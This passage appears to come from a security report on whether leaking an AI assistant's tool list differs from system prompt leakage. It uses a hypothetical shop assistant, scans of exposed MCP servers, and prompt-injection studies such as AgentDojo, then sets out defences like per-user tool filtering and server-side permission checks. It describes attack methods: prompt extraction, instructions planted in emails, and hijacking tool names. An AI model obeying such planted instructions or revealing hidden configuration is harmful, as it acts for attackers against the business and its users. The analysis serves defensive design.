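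No study appears to have compared how often finished products disclose their instructions with how often they disclose their tool lists, using the same products, attacks and unit of counting. Other research on prompt extraction doesn't fill this gap, partly because some of it counts instructions and tool details together, as Li and colleagues' keyword score does.

### Routes that bypass the model

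Some applications show their tools deliberately. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that applications show clearly when the model uses a tool and ask the user to confirm operations. Beretta and colleagues note that VS Code and Claude Desktop let users switch individual tools from a server on and off. Those users can therefore see the tools' names. This makes sense for a programmer who chose the tools and is responsible for what they do. If the shop's developers accidentally left a similar display on in the customer chat, it could show the name `link_accounts` to anyone whose session used that tool.

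Hiding tool calls on the web page doesn't keep them secret if they still reach the customer's browser. If the shop's server sends every tool call to the browser and the page doesn't display it, a customer can open the browser's developer tools and read the tool names and arguments in the network traffic. It would be worse if the browser assembled the whole request for the model, because the traffic would then contain all twelve tool definitions and the system prompt. As with WhatsApp's help pages, the customer only has to look at data the company has already sent.

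A tool server can disclose still more, because part of its purpose is to list its tools for applications. Under MCP, an application sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions, in several pages if the list is long. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server may return a different set depending on the caller's authorisation, so tools can be filtered per user. If the set has not changed, the server should return it in the same order each time, so that applications can store and reuse the list.

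That version also removed the opening exchange in which the application and the server identified themselves, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). Each request now carries the necessary details. The old exchange didn't keep strangers out, since any program could complete it, but requesting a tool list is now even simpler.

If the shop put its twelve tools on an MCP server that anyone could reach without logging in, one request would return every name, description and schema. The attacker wouldn't need to persuade a model to reveal them or worry that it had made something up. The shop can avoid this by running its tools inside its own software, with no public server to query. The courier's server might still return the definition of `track_parcel` to anyone, though the courier may not mind.

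A server's tool list may differ from the assistant's, because the shop's application might withhold some tools from the model and add others from elsewhere. A stranger who finds the server learns which tools it offers but not which ones a customer's session includes.

### How many servers list their tools without a login

Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that `tools/list` provides a machine-readable inventory of a server's tools and that the MCP specification leaves authentication optional. The first version of the specification, from November 2024, was written mainly for local use and didn't require remote servers to have a login. Since March 2025, the specification has prescribed OAuth 2.1, a common standard for granting one program access to another, for servers that use its authorisation process.

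Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most informative count of live MCP servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took candidates from two search engines for internet-connected systems and sent each one an MCP opening message, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that one wasn't a real MCP server.

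| Login required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the 3,233 open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. Some owners presumably want their servers open, for example to offer public information. But one server in the selection belonged to a company's customer-management system and was meant for internal use. It required no login, so anyone who connected could use its tools to query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The missing login was a much bigger problem than the disclosed tool list.

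*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, gives a higher figure. As of 28 April 2026, Censys had found 12,520 reachable MCP services, and 11,379 of them (91%) listed at least one tool for its scanner. Censys read the lists but did not run any tools. By 6 May it had counted more than 21,000 servers. The 91% probably overstates how common open servers are, because the count might leave out servers that require a login before responding to an MCP message. An earlier survey by the security company Knostic may have the same bias. Knostic found 1,862 servers, checked 119 by hand, and obtained a tool list from all 119 without logging in.

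Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require an API key. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but only 41% were completely open. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, so any count goes out of date quickly.

A tool list can reveal what a service does and what software it runs. Censys classified 356 services as e-commerce, with tools for product catalogues, shopping carts, stock and orders. About 90 servers advertised tools with names such as `run_command`, which suggest that a caller can run commands on the machine. One server, named `mac-bridge`, offered access to a command line and the clipboard, apparently on someone's personal laptop. Censys also found that 42.6% of services had exactly the same tool names as at least one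 other service, so a stranger who knows one service can often recognise the software behind another.

Even a list taken directly from a server can be misleading. A server named `prod-corp-mcp-server` advertised a production database configuration and what looked like many API keys. Censys thinks the server was most likely a decoy for attackers or an invented test system, since none of the configuration data appeared genuine.

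## Whether tool-list disclosure is a separate weakness

The shop wants to hide two facts from its customers: the £25 refund limit in its system prompt and the account-linking ability in its tool list. A customer could learn both in one conversation, so the developers might reasonably treat the two disclosures as one weakness with one fix. Tool-list disclosure is worth testing and fixing separately only if protecting the prompt would leave the tool list exposed, or if the tool list helps an attacker in a way the prompt doesn't.

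### The case for a single weakness

The model receives the system prompt and the tool definitions in one sequence, so if it can copy its instructions into a reply, it can copy the tool definitions just as easily. The only safeguard within the model against either disclosure is its training to refuse.

Li and colleagues count tools as part of the system prompt, which they divide into up to five components: role-play, formatting, tool integration, logical reasoning and safety mechanisms. Their keyword score also counts the names of tools and parameters. For some products, it would be hard to separate the tool list from the rest of the prompt. The system prompt of AppAgent, one of the phone agents they attacked, explains functions for tapping, typing, long-pressing and swiping, each with its parameters and an example, so anyone who extracts the whole prompt also gets the tool list.

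Companies that sell security tests also tend to file tests for system prompt leakage and tool-list disclosure together under LLM07, OWASP's entry on system prompt leakage. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, separates them. It lists system prompt extraction as one technique and puts tool definitions under another, the discovery of an AI agent's configuration, along with the agent's knowledge sources and the events that trigger the agent.

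These classifications don't settle the question, because they serve different purposes. OWASP writes for developers, who may be able to fix several leaks with one change, while ATLAS describes the steps of an attack. An attacker who wants to know whether an assistant can send email has a reason to look for its tools, even if a single mistake exposed both the tools and the instructions. OWASP also has an entry, Excessive Agency, for assistants with more tools or permissions than they need. It concerns what an assistant can do, regardless of who knows about it, so a disclosed tool list doesn't clearly belong there either.

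### A published prompt and an assistant without tools

Suppose the shop moves its refund limit into code and then publishes its system prompt, as xAI has done with Grok's. The published prompt includes the rules about tone but doesn't mention account linking, which appears only in the definition of `link_accounts`. The prompt can no longer be leaked because it is public, but a customer can still get the assistant to reveal that it links accounts. A defence that protected only the instructions wouldn't prevent that.

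The writing coach is the opposite case. Its maker keeps the instructions secret and gives the model no tools, so there is no tool list to disclose. A competitor who extracts the instructions has taken most of what makes the product valuable.

Each disclosure can therefore happen without the other. That alone does not make them different kinds of weakness, because any two parts of a prompt can be disclosed separately. The shop could publish its rules about tone and keep a refund rule secret, but a leak of the refund rule would still be the same kind of weakness as a leak of a tone rule. Someone who prefers a single category could also reply that the shop published only part of the model's input and the customer extracted the rest. Tool lists deserve their own category only if they differ from instructions in how they are disclosed, what protects them, or what harm follows.

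### Exact names and aliases

A developer can reword an instruction without changing its effect, and ProxyPrompt can replace the text with numbers. A tool's name seems harder to disguise. The harness checks the name in the model's output against its function names, so a call to `link_acounts`, with one letter missing, fails. The model has to be able to write the exact name, and training it never to do so would disable the tool.

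But the name can be any string, as long as the model and the harness use the same one. The harness could present the tool to the model as `tool_7` and translate each call back to `link_accounts`. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) similarly propose giving each tool a permanent internal identifier as well as its public name, but their aim is to stop an impostor from taking a tool's place by copying its name.

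An alias may make the assistant perform worse, since models use names to choose between tools. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes names, descriptions and parameter schemas as the information that most commonly guides this choice. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) measured the effect of unsuitable names in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, chat, travel and banking tasks. Adding threatening words to a tool's name lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks that needed the tool by 5.36 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.71 to 10.00). A meaningless name such as `tool_7` might have a larger or smaller effect, because threatening words could make the model avoid the tool.

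An alias also hides only the name of the shop's tool, but the shop needs to hide what the tool does. The shop still has to explain in the description that the tool finds accounts belonging to the same person, or the model won't call it at the right times. The model can then reveal account linking to a customer without naming the tool.

If the shop did care about the tool's name, it could keep the name out of replies more easily than almost anything else in the configuration, because ordinary code can search the visible text for `link_accounts` without changing the tool calls. The need for an exact name therefore gives little reason to treat tool lists separately. The shop also has to keep the tool's description in the model's input, but the same is true of the tone rules.

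### Questions about what the assistant can do

The shop can reasonably have its assistant refuse every question about its instructions, because it loses little by doing so. But if the assistant also refuses to say what it can do, customers won't know whether to ask it for a refund or phone the shop. The assistant therefore has to decide which questions about its tools to answer.

Describing abilities without naming tools, as promptfoo's rule allows, is enough for the four customer tools. The shop can write one sentence that offers to find orders, track parcels, start returns and request refunds, and the assistant can repeat it whenever someone asks.

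This doesn't help with account linking, because a plain description of that ability would reveal the secret. If a customer asks whether the assistant can tell that two accounts belong to the same person, it can say yes, give a false answer, or decline. Declining suggests the assistant has something to hide, unless it also declines to discuss abilities it doesn't have. Consistently declining would protect the secret better, but a customer who asked about gift wrapping would get an evasive answer instead of a simple no.

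Instructions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The customer in OWASP's bank example needs to know about the $5,000 daily limit. But a developer can keep most of a prompt secret with a few exceptions, whereas customers need to know about most of the tools they are entitled to use. Instructions and tools therefore need different disclosure policies, and the one for tools may be harder for a model to follow. Wu and colleagues' test of defences weakly supports this, since tool details still leaked sometimes after instructions had stopped leaking.

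### Servers that list their tools

Many MCP servers give their tool definitions to anyone who connects. Prompts can bypass the model as well, as WhatsApp's and Claude Code's did.

WhatsApp exposed its instructions by mistake, and Claude Code's prompts were readable because the program runs on users' computers. A tool server, by contrast, lists its tools because applications can't use them otherwise. A developer might keep the system prompt completely secret and still offer the tool list at a public network address. Changing the prompt, the model's training or the reply filter would not affect access to the list.

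This is the best practical reason to treat tool-list disclosure separately. The fix is an access rule on a server that another team or company may run. But the argument applies only to products that have such a server. If the shop runs all twelve tools inside its own software, a stranger has no tool server to query. The other routes around the model, such as the traffic to a customer's browser, can expose instructions as well as tools.

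### Rules and possible actions

Customers can learn how the assistant makes decisions from a leaked prompt, and what it could do from a leaked tool list. For example, a customer who learns from the prompt that cheap goods can be refunded without a return can claim a refund on every cheap item they buy. If the tool list shows that the assistant can approve refunds, cancel orders and change delivery addresses, the customer knows which actions to try to get it to take.

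In practice, the two overlap a good deal. Prompts often describe actions because they include instructions on when to use each tool. Tool descriptions can also contain rules. The shop's developers might well put the £25 limit in the description of `request_refund`, and it would then leak with the tool list even if nobody extracted the system prompt.

An attacker can still infer what works today more reliably from a tool list than from a system prompt. A sentence about discounts in the system prompt could be left over from a promotion that ended last year, whereas a tool definition normally has a working function behind it. The harness will run that function if the model calls it and no other check intervenes.

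Whether customers can exploit a disclosed tool depends on the shop's other permission checks. If the shop's software verifies every user's rights, revealing that the assistant can approve refunds does little harm by itself. Account linking is an exception, because the shop wants to hide the practice itself, and no permission check can make it secret again once it is disclosed.

It makes sense, then, to test for tool-list disclosure separately and make someone responsible for it, mainly because a developer who has protected the prompt still has to secure a server and write a policy on disclosing the product's abilities. Within the chat, prompt leaks and tool-list leaks have the same cause. How much harm a disclosed tool list does is less clear.

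### What a recovered prompt adds to an attack

Li and colleagues report the largest effect of a disclosed configuration on later attacks. They tried a prompt injection against GPT-4o, first without a recovered prompt and then with the versions recovered by six extraction methods. The table also shows the share of the true prompts' keywords that each method recovered. All figures are percentages.

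| Source of the recovered prompt | Keywords recovered | Injection success |
|---|---|---|
| No recovered prompt | – | 13.33 |
| output2prompt | 0.34 | 40.67 |
| PRSA | 4.79 | 52.67 |
| Direct request | 16.53 | 54.00 |
| Request to continue a text | 19.96 | 66.67 |
| T-GPS | 10.38 | 70.67 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89 | 76.67 |

The researchers also changed the injection's wording when they added a recovered prompt, which may explain much of the gain. Even the nearly empty prompts recovered by output2prompt raised success by 27.34 percentage points, 43% of ExtraHerO's gain. The smallest improvement is given as 6.67% in the paper's text, which doesn't match its table.

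Li and colleagues say poor recoveries still bring gains because an injection can work despite errors in the recovered text, as long as the critical constraints are there. That can't explain output2prompt's gains, because its recovered versions contained hardly any constraints. The recovered content may still have helped, since success across the six methods tends to rise with the share of keywords recovered (correlation about 0.81). But six methods are too few to be confident about this, and T-GPS beat the request to continue a text despite recovering about half as many keywords.

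To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test the new wording with an unrelated or invented prompt. Even then, they would have learned little about tools, because the injection only had to make the model print a fixed sentence, which requires no tools.

The same paper's test on agents that operate a screen comes closer. The attacker runs a website and wants to stop visitors' agents from completing their tasks. Without a recovered prompt, the attacker puts text on the page telling the agent to finish its task immediately and do nothing else. With one, the attacker uses another model to choose an action from the prompt that would stop the agent, and names that action in the otherwise unchanged text.

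According to the paper, ExtraHerO improved on the older extraction methods by an average of 30.5% in this test. The older methods had recovered almost no keywords from most of these agents, so their injections probably named actions that didn't exist. The attack did less well on the web agent BrowserUse, where the researchers found they could use `open_tab`, a tool named in the recovered prompt, to send the agent to a page that trapped it.

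This suggests that knowing a real action's name can help an attacker. But the attacker had the whole recovered prompt, including any rules and output format, and Li and colleagues didn't test the list of actions alone. Most agents have some way to end a task, so an attacker could often guess that such an action exists. It would be much harder for an outsider to guess that a shop's assistant can link accounts.

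### Knowing the right names

Other experiments have tested smaller pieces of knowledge. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put malicious requests in the data that an agent's tools returned, such as emails and web pages. Its main attack poses as an important message from the user to the model, and the experiment varied whether the message used the right names for the user and the model. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with banking tasks and attacks that tried to email the user's personal data to a stranger. Both studies used GPT-4o. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

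| Names in the message | 2024, all tasks | 2025, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "The user" and "the model" | 45.8 | 12.69 |
| Wrong user | 23.2 | 11.1 |
| Wrong model | 23.7 | 11.1 |
| Right user | 46.1 | 15.8 |
| Right model | 44.8 | 14.25 |
| Both right | 47.7 | 16.79 |

Knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points in 2024, or about 12 of the benchmark's 629 cases, and 4.1 points in 2025. These effects are small for a test of this kind. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a later reimplementation of the benchmark, reports 31.4% for the same attack on the same version of GPT-4o, compared with 47.69% originally. Rebuilding the test software therefore changed the result by about 16 points, more than eight times the 2024 effect of knowing the names.

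In the 2024 study, a wrong name roughly halved the success rate. In the 2025 study, it lowered the rate by only 1.59 percentage points, equivalent to one case in 63. Neither study tested wrong tool names, but if the larger effect also holds for tools, an attacker who relies on a made-up tool list could do worse than one who names no tool.

The 2024 study also shows that the tools an agent has can matter far more than what the attacker knows. When Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools it needed before reading any outside data, the attack success rate fell to 7.5%.

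Attackers may not need to know a tool's name. The model that reads the injected text already has the tool list, so if an attacker asks it to email a security code to an address, it can find the email tool itself. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, adding threatening words to the name of a tool the attack required lowered the success rate by only half a point, well within the uncertainty range.

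Zenity Labs' *Tools of the Trade* looks at tool names more directly. It compares the phrasing of successes and failures among 544 injection attempts on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Text that named the tool seemed to work better than text that referred to it vaguely. But in the paper's examples, the text that names the tool also states the desired action more clearly, so the name may not be the cause. Zenity colleagues who test commercial systems found the opposite with one closed frontier model, which treated messages as suspicious when they used an explicit tool name. That reaction is understandable because few customers would type a name like `approve_refund`.

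The AgentDojo software, distributed by ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, also includes an attack named `tool_knowledge`, in which the attacker knows the tools. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection Defense on AgentDojo Banking and Slack suites*, which collects published results, lists a success rate of 17.06% for this attack against the small model Llama3-8B, compared with 10.9% for the important-message attack.

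This figure comes closest to measuring the benefit of knowing the tools, but it is second-hand and describes a weak model that completed only 35% of its ordinary tasks. The two attacks probably also differ in more than tool names. Each malicious task in AgentDojo comes with the sequence of tool calls that would carry it out, so an attacker who knows the sequence can give the model a complete plan.

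### Attackers who can add a tool

Exact names matter more to an attacker who can add tools of their own. Lee and colleagues studied WebMCP, a protocol that lets websites offer tools to visiting AI agents. Their attacker controls a script on the page, such as an advertising component. In one attack, which requires knowing a real tool's name, the script registered a malicious tool under that name before the website registered the real one. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent data to the malicious tool in every run.

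Zhang and colleagues also use real tool names in one type of attack, in which a malicious copy of a harmless tool has the same name with `_v1` added. The shop's customers can't register tools, but the courier can offer new ones through its server. Exact names would therefore be more useful to a malicious courier than to a customer.

Lee and colleagues also tested adding tools whose names were not copied from existing tools. When the name and description were both neutral, none of the three models called the tool. When the tool had a plausible business name such as `report_formatter`, the models called it in 39% of runs on average, ranging from 12% for Gemini to 55% for GPT-5.4.

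The paper attributes the 39% to the name alone in one place, but elsewhere it says that the description warned of display problems if the agent skipped the step, so the name may explain only part of the effect. The comparison also varied how the attacker's own tool looked, not what the attacker knew about the website's tools. An attacker could think of the name `report_formatter` just from knowing that the website produces reports.

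### An experiment on the tool list alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of knowing the tool list. In some, the attack's wording or the attacker's other information changed too, and others didn't vary knowledge of the list at all. Researchers could isolate the effect by testing a copy of the shop's assistant, with the same twelve tools and the same permissions for every user, and changing only what the attacker receives.

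| What the attacker receives | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One sentence saying that the assistant works for an online shop | What an attacker can guess |
| The true instructions, without any mention of tools | The value of knowing the rules |
| The true tool list | The value of knowing the possible actions |
| An invented tool list of the same length and style | The effect of specific but false details |
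| The true instructions and the true tool list | Any extra value from having both |

The researchers would hand over these documents directly, so that extraction errors couldn't affect the result. The design needs the invented list because an injection may become more persuasive simply by containing specific-looking details, as output2prompt's result suggests. Comparing the true list with the invented one would show whether the details have to be correct.

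The attacker in the test should be a program that writes an injection, observes the result and revises its text, with the same number of attempts in every condition. A fixed attack text would be a poor test because a real attacker would use the tool list to choose a goal as well as to word a request. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly recommends that tests of agent hijacking adapt the attacks to each system, examine results for individual tasks as well as the average, and measure success over multiple attempts.

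The attack goals should include some actions that an outsider would expect, such as requesting a refund, and some that they wouldn't, such as looking up a customer's linked accounts. If the true tool list helped only with the unexpected actions, it would be useful because it revealed that those actions exist, and hiding the exact tool names would achieve little. The researchers should check the shop's database, rather than the assistant's replies, to see whether an attack succeeded.

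The experiment would need about 900 independent attempts in each condition to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 15% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference as small as the one Alizadeh and colleagues found between no names and two right names would take nearly 1,200. Repeated attempts at one goal aren't independent, so the researchers would also need many goals and preferably several products.

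If the true tool list helped an attacker more than both the invented list and the true instructions, tool-list disclosure would cause a harm of its own. If the true instructions helped just as much, the case for a separate category would depend on the two kinds of disclosure happening in different ways and needing different fixes.

The researchers should then repeat the comparison with server-side authorisation switched on. A customer's attempts to approve a refund should fail, whatever they know about the tools. A complaint email could still succeed, because the assistant reads it in an employee's session and acts with that employee's permissions. The check would accept any refund the employee is entitled to approve, even one requested by the email's writer. In a shop that checks permissions properly, the writer of such an email probably gains the most from knowing that the approval tool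 exists.

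## What designers can do about the tool list

The shop can't stop every customer from learning that its assistant has a refund-approval tool, but it can make that knowledge useless by using ordinary code to control who may approve refunds. Most of the tool list then no longer needs to be secret, and the shop can concentrate on the few abilities whose existence it wants to hide, such as account linking.

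### A refund request that fails

Suppose a customer reads on a forum that the assistant has a tool named `approve_refund`. She tells the assistant she is a manager and asks it to use the tool on order 48213. In the simple build, the model has all twelve tool definitions, so it may write the call.

The harness receives the call and attaches the customer's account number and her role, "customer", which the shop's server recorded when she logged in. The server-side authorisation code then looks up which roles may use `approve_refund`. Only staff may, so the code rejects the call and the refund function never runs.

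If she asks for a refund in the ordinary way, the model calls `request_refund`, which customers may use. The code then checks whether order 48213 belongs to her account. If it does, the refund software applies the £25 rule.

Nothing the customer types can change her role, because the shop's tool definition doesn't let the model supply it. If `approve_refund` had a `user_role` parameter, the model would fill it in from the conversation, and a customer who claimed to be a manager might get "staff" into that field. The definition should leave out every value that the permission check relies on.

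Knowing the tool's name therefore doesn't let her do anything more. If she had asked for an approved refund without naming the tool, the same call would have been made and rejected.

OWASP advises making such checks deterministic and auditable, which rules out leaving them to a language model. The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, describes the same sequence for MCP servers: on every request, the server identifies the calling user, checks whether that user may use the requested tool, and allows or denies the call. Permissions can also control what a tool returns. In another OpenFGA example, an administrator gets all documents from a tool, while a content editor gets only the public ones. The shop's `find_order` could likewise let employees retrieve any order but customers only their own.

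### Planted text in an employee's session

The permission check offers much less protection against a complaint email with hidden instructions. A call to approve the writer's refund carries the permissions of the employee who opened the email, so the check accepts it. The code can identify whose session the call came from but not whose instructions prompted it. Security researchers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate permissions uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

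The shop could limit `approve_refund` to the order the employee has open. This would stop an email from triggering refunds on other orders, but the email's writer probably wants a refund on her own order, which is the one the employee has open.

A confirmation step covers this case better. The harness shows the employee the order and the amount, and runs the tool only after a click. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends asking for confirmation on sensitive operations and showing the user a tool's inputs before the call. But people get used to clicking. Beretta and colleagues point out that in the GitHub attack described earlier, the agent needs no confirmation if the developer has switched on "always allow". An employee who handles eighty refunds a day might want the same setting, so the shop could ask for confirmation only above a certain amount and cap the total refunded without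 it.

The shop could also withhold `approve_refund` while the assistant is reading email. The model then can't call the tool, whatever the email says.

### Giving the model only the user's tools

A permission check also doesn't stop the assistant from talking about tools. *Your Planner Knows About Tools Your User Can't Call*, a blog post on agent design, describes a free-tier user who asks a support assistant for a refund and is told that only managers can issue one. The refusal is correct, but the user learns from it that the assistant's software can issue refunds and which role controls this. The shop would hardly mind this disclosure, but a similar refusal about linked accounts would give away its secret.

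Per-user tool filtering prevents this by giving the model only the definitions that the current user is entitled to use. In the shop, it would work like this:

1. The harness reads the user's role from the login session.
2. Ordinary code goes through the twelve tools and selects those that this role may use.
3. The harness puts the selected definitions into the model's input. A customer's session gets four, and an employee's gets all twelve.
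4. When the model calls a tool, the authorisation code checks the user's permission again, in case the filter has a fault.

In a customer's session, the model can't recite the other eight definitions because it never receives them. Rewording the request can't change this, so filtering avoids the main weakness of refusal training and confidentiality instructions. The model may still guess, as the customer may, that a shop has some way to approve refunds.

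Filtering shouldn't make the assistant worse at choosing tools, and may make it slightly better. *Live API-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of tool calling, found that agents chose correctly more often when they had fewer tools to choose from. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a guide for developers, says that Claude gets significantly worse at choosing tools when it has 30 to 50 of them, so cutting a list from twelve tools to four probably won't change much. No published work seems to measure the effect of filtering on lists this short, or how much filtering reduces disclosure in practice.

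Several companies already filter the tools on their MCP servers by *scope*, a named permission attached to the access token that a program presents. The identity-management company Okta, for instance, has one scope for reading user records and another for managing them.

| Server | Tools in the list | If the caller lacks permission |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Only those that the token's scopes allow | The call returns an error |
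| GitHub, older access tokens | Only those that the token's scopes allow | The tool is absent from the list |
| GitHub, newer fine-grained tokens | All | GitHub's own interface enforces permissions |
| Progress | Only those that the client's scopes allow | The call returns an error that names the problem as missing scope |

Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* describes both the filter and the second check when a tool is called. GitHub (2026) says its filter reduces clutter and prevents failed operations. The filter can't be meant to keep the tools secret, because GitHub's server is open source and anyone can read the full list. So the documentation shows that filtering is practical, but not that these companies rely on it for secrecy.

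Okta's server filters the list once, after login. If the shop did the same and then removed an employee's refund rights at noon, the assistant might still describe the refund tool that afternoon, although the second check would reject the call. OpenFGA recommends filtering on every request, which keeps the list current but requires more lookups.

### How a hidden tool can still show

Filtering the definitions achieves little if other text in the model's input mentions the missing tools. The shop's system prompt might contain the line "never tell customers about `link_accounts`". The description of `request_refund` might mention that staff complete the request with `approve_refund`. Tool results can also reveal account linking, as early as the first order lookup, if `find_order` returns a database record with a field named `linked_accounts`. After an employee takes over a chat and hands it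 back, the history may also contain calls to staff tools.

The shop can assemble the complete input for a customer's session and automatically search it for the exact names of the eight missing tools. Someone also has to read the text, because a search won't find a sentence such as "we match customers by payment card".

A less obvious danger is that a shared cache could give one user's tool list to another. Programs often store a tool list to avoid requesting it again. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now state with each list how long it stays fresh and whether caches may share it. A list marked "private" is specific to one user's permissions, while caches may give a list marked "public" to anyone.

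Suppose the shop puts its tools on an MCP server behind a gateway that handles everyone's traffic, and a developer marks the tool lists as public, which lets the gateway cache and share them for an hour. At nine o'clock an employee's session requests the list, and the gateway stores all twelve definitions. At five past nine a customer's session requests the list and gets the stored copy. The server's filter works, but the second request never reaches it. The authorisation code will still reject any staff action, but the model can now reveal account linking to the customer.

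Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, part of the documentation for the official Python software kit, warns about this and calls the setting "a label, not a lock". By default, the kit marks every list as private and already out of date, so the problem arises only if a developer changes the setting. The documentation says to separate users' private entries in a shared store by a verified identity, such as the user named in a validated token. If the program accepted an unverified identity from the request, a customer could claim to be an employee and receive that employee's list.

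*Your Planner Knows About Tools Your User Can't Call* also warns against sharing the prompt caches that model providers use to save on repeated processing. Sharing them is less dangerous where the provider reuses earlier work only for identical text. A customer's input differs from an employee's at the first missing tool, so the provider processes everything from that point afresh. The shop would pay little for two cached versions, one for each role. A company that gave every user a different list would lose much of the saving from caching.

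The tool server has to apply the same filter as the harness. If the harness withholds eight tools but the server lists all twelve to any customer who logs in, a customer can bypass the assistant and get the full list from the server. The harness also has to pass on each user's permissions. If it connects with a single key that has every right, which many developers would find easier, the server can't distinguish a customer's request from an employee's. Storing the user's identity when the connection opens doesn't solve this, because the July 2026 specification doesn't allow the list to vary by connection.

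Error messages can reveal tools that the server's filter hides. Progress, a software company, hides tools from clients that lack the right scopes, but if a client calls a hidden tool, the server returns an insufficient-scope error with instructions for obtaining the right ones. If the shop's server did this, a customer could try `link_accounts` and a made-up name, `merge_accounts`, and the different errors would show which one exists. The shop can avoid this by returning the same "unknown tool" error for both. Progress's message is more useful to an employee who needs to request access, though, so the shop might use it for staff and return "unknown tool" to customers.

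### Loading definitions only when needed

With *deferred loading*, the harness or the model provider keeps most tool definitions out of the model's input until the model searches for them. Developers adopt it mainly to save tokens. In Anthropic's version, the developer sends all the definitions with the request but marks some as deferred. The model first receives a search tool and the definitions that aren't deferred. When it needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and parameters of the deferred tools, and Anthropic's software adds the three to five best matches to the conversation. These remain available in later turns.

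Unlike filtering, deferred loading only delays disclosure unless the search for tools also enforces permissions. The model can't recite a deferred definition at the start of a chat, but a customer can ask whether the assistant can find accounts that belong to the same person. The model may then search for such a tool and load `link_accounts`.

OpenAI's *Tool search* describes two arrangements. In the first, OpenAI searches the deferred tools that the developer declared in the request. In the second, the developer's own application does the search, which OpenAI recommends when the available tools depend on something the application controls, such as the state of a customer's account. Either arrangement is safe if the shop filters the tools for the current user, by declaring only that user's tools in the first or searching only those tools in the second.

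Deferred loading can also reveal tools in new ways. Anthropic advises developers to list the categories of searchable tools in the system prompt to guide the model's searches. A line about "fraud and account matching" would reveal what the shop is hiding to the model, and possibly to the customer. The response stream also includes the search results, with the names of the tools found, so customers can read those names if the shop's server forwards the whole stream to the browser.

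In tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, tool search maintained or improved accuracy with long tool lists. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, in internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic sells the feature and doesn't give the number of tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026), a developer's article, cites an OpenAI test on 250 tasks with 36 tool servers, in which tool search used 47% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

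Neither result says much about the shop. Anthropic expects less benefit with fewer than ten tools, and a customer's session needs only four.

### Splitting the work between two models

The shop could also divide the assistant in two. One model talks to the customer and has no shop tools except a way to send requests to a second model, the executor, which has the tools but never talks to the customer. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access and giving each agent only the permissions its task requires.

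The user-facing model can't recite the executor's tool definitions, because they aren't in its input. But if the connection between the models carries free text, a customer might persuade the user-facing model to send the executor the question "which tools do you have?" and repeat the answer. JustAsk obtained the prompts of Claude Code's subagents in a similar way, by having the main agent question them.

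The shop can close this route by replacing free text with a form. The first model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in an order number, and the executor returns a status and perhaps an amount. Ordinary code could carry out requests this rigid, so the shop may not need a second model. Using two models makes more sense for work that can't fit on a form, such as investigating a disputed delivery, but they would then need to exchange free text, so the leak can return.

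Splitting can also reduce the danger from complaint emails. A model without tools extracts the order number and complaint type from the email. The executor, which can approve refunds, receives only those two values, so an instruction planted in the email can't reach it directly. The instruction can still make the first model report the wrong order number or complaint type, so an employee should confirm the refund as before.

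Each handover adds a model call, which costs money and makes the customer wait, and the executor may lack a detail the customer mentioned. No one seems to have measured how splitting an assistant this way to hide its tools affects which tool it chooses.

### Aliases and short descriptions

An alias such as `tool_7`, as explained earlier, hides a tool's name but not its purpose. Three studies help to estimate what it costs.

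*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of 15 tools with `tool_00` to `tool_14` but kept their descriptions and parameters. The table shows how often small open models then called the right tool.

| Model | Real names | Anonymous names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trained to follow instructions | 100% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base version | 73% | 47% |
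| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |

*Live API-Bench* made a harsher change, replacing the names of functions and their arguments with uninformative ones. Performance fell by only about 3% in one collection of 1,200 functions, each with a detailed description. It fell to nearly zero in two other collections, where the tools are much more generic and hard to tell apart by their descriptions.

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested how models choose between competing tools. Changing a tool's name had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 comparisons, and parameter schemas mattered more. When tools for the same task differed only in name, four of the models picked the first one in 79% to 96% of trials. But choosing between tools that do the same thing is a different problem from finding `link_accounts` among twelve tools that do different things.

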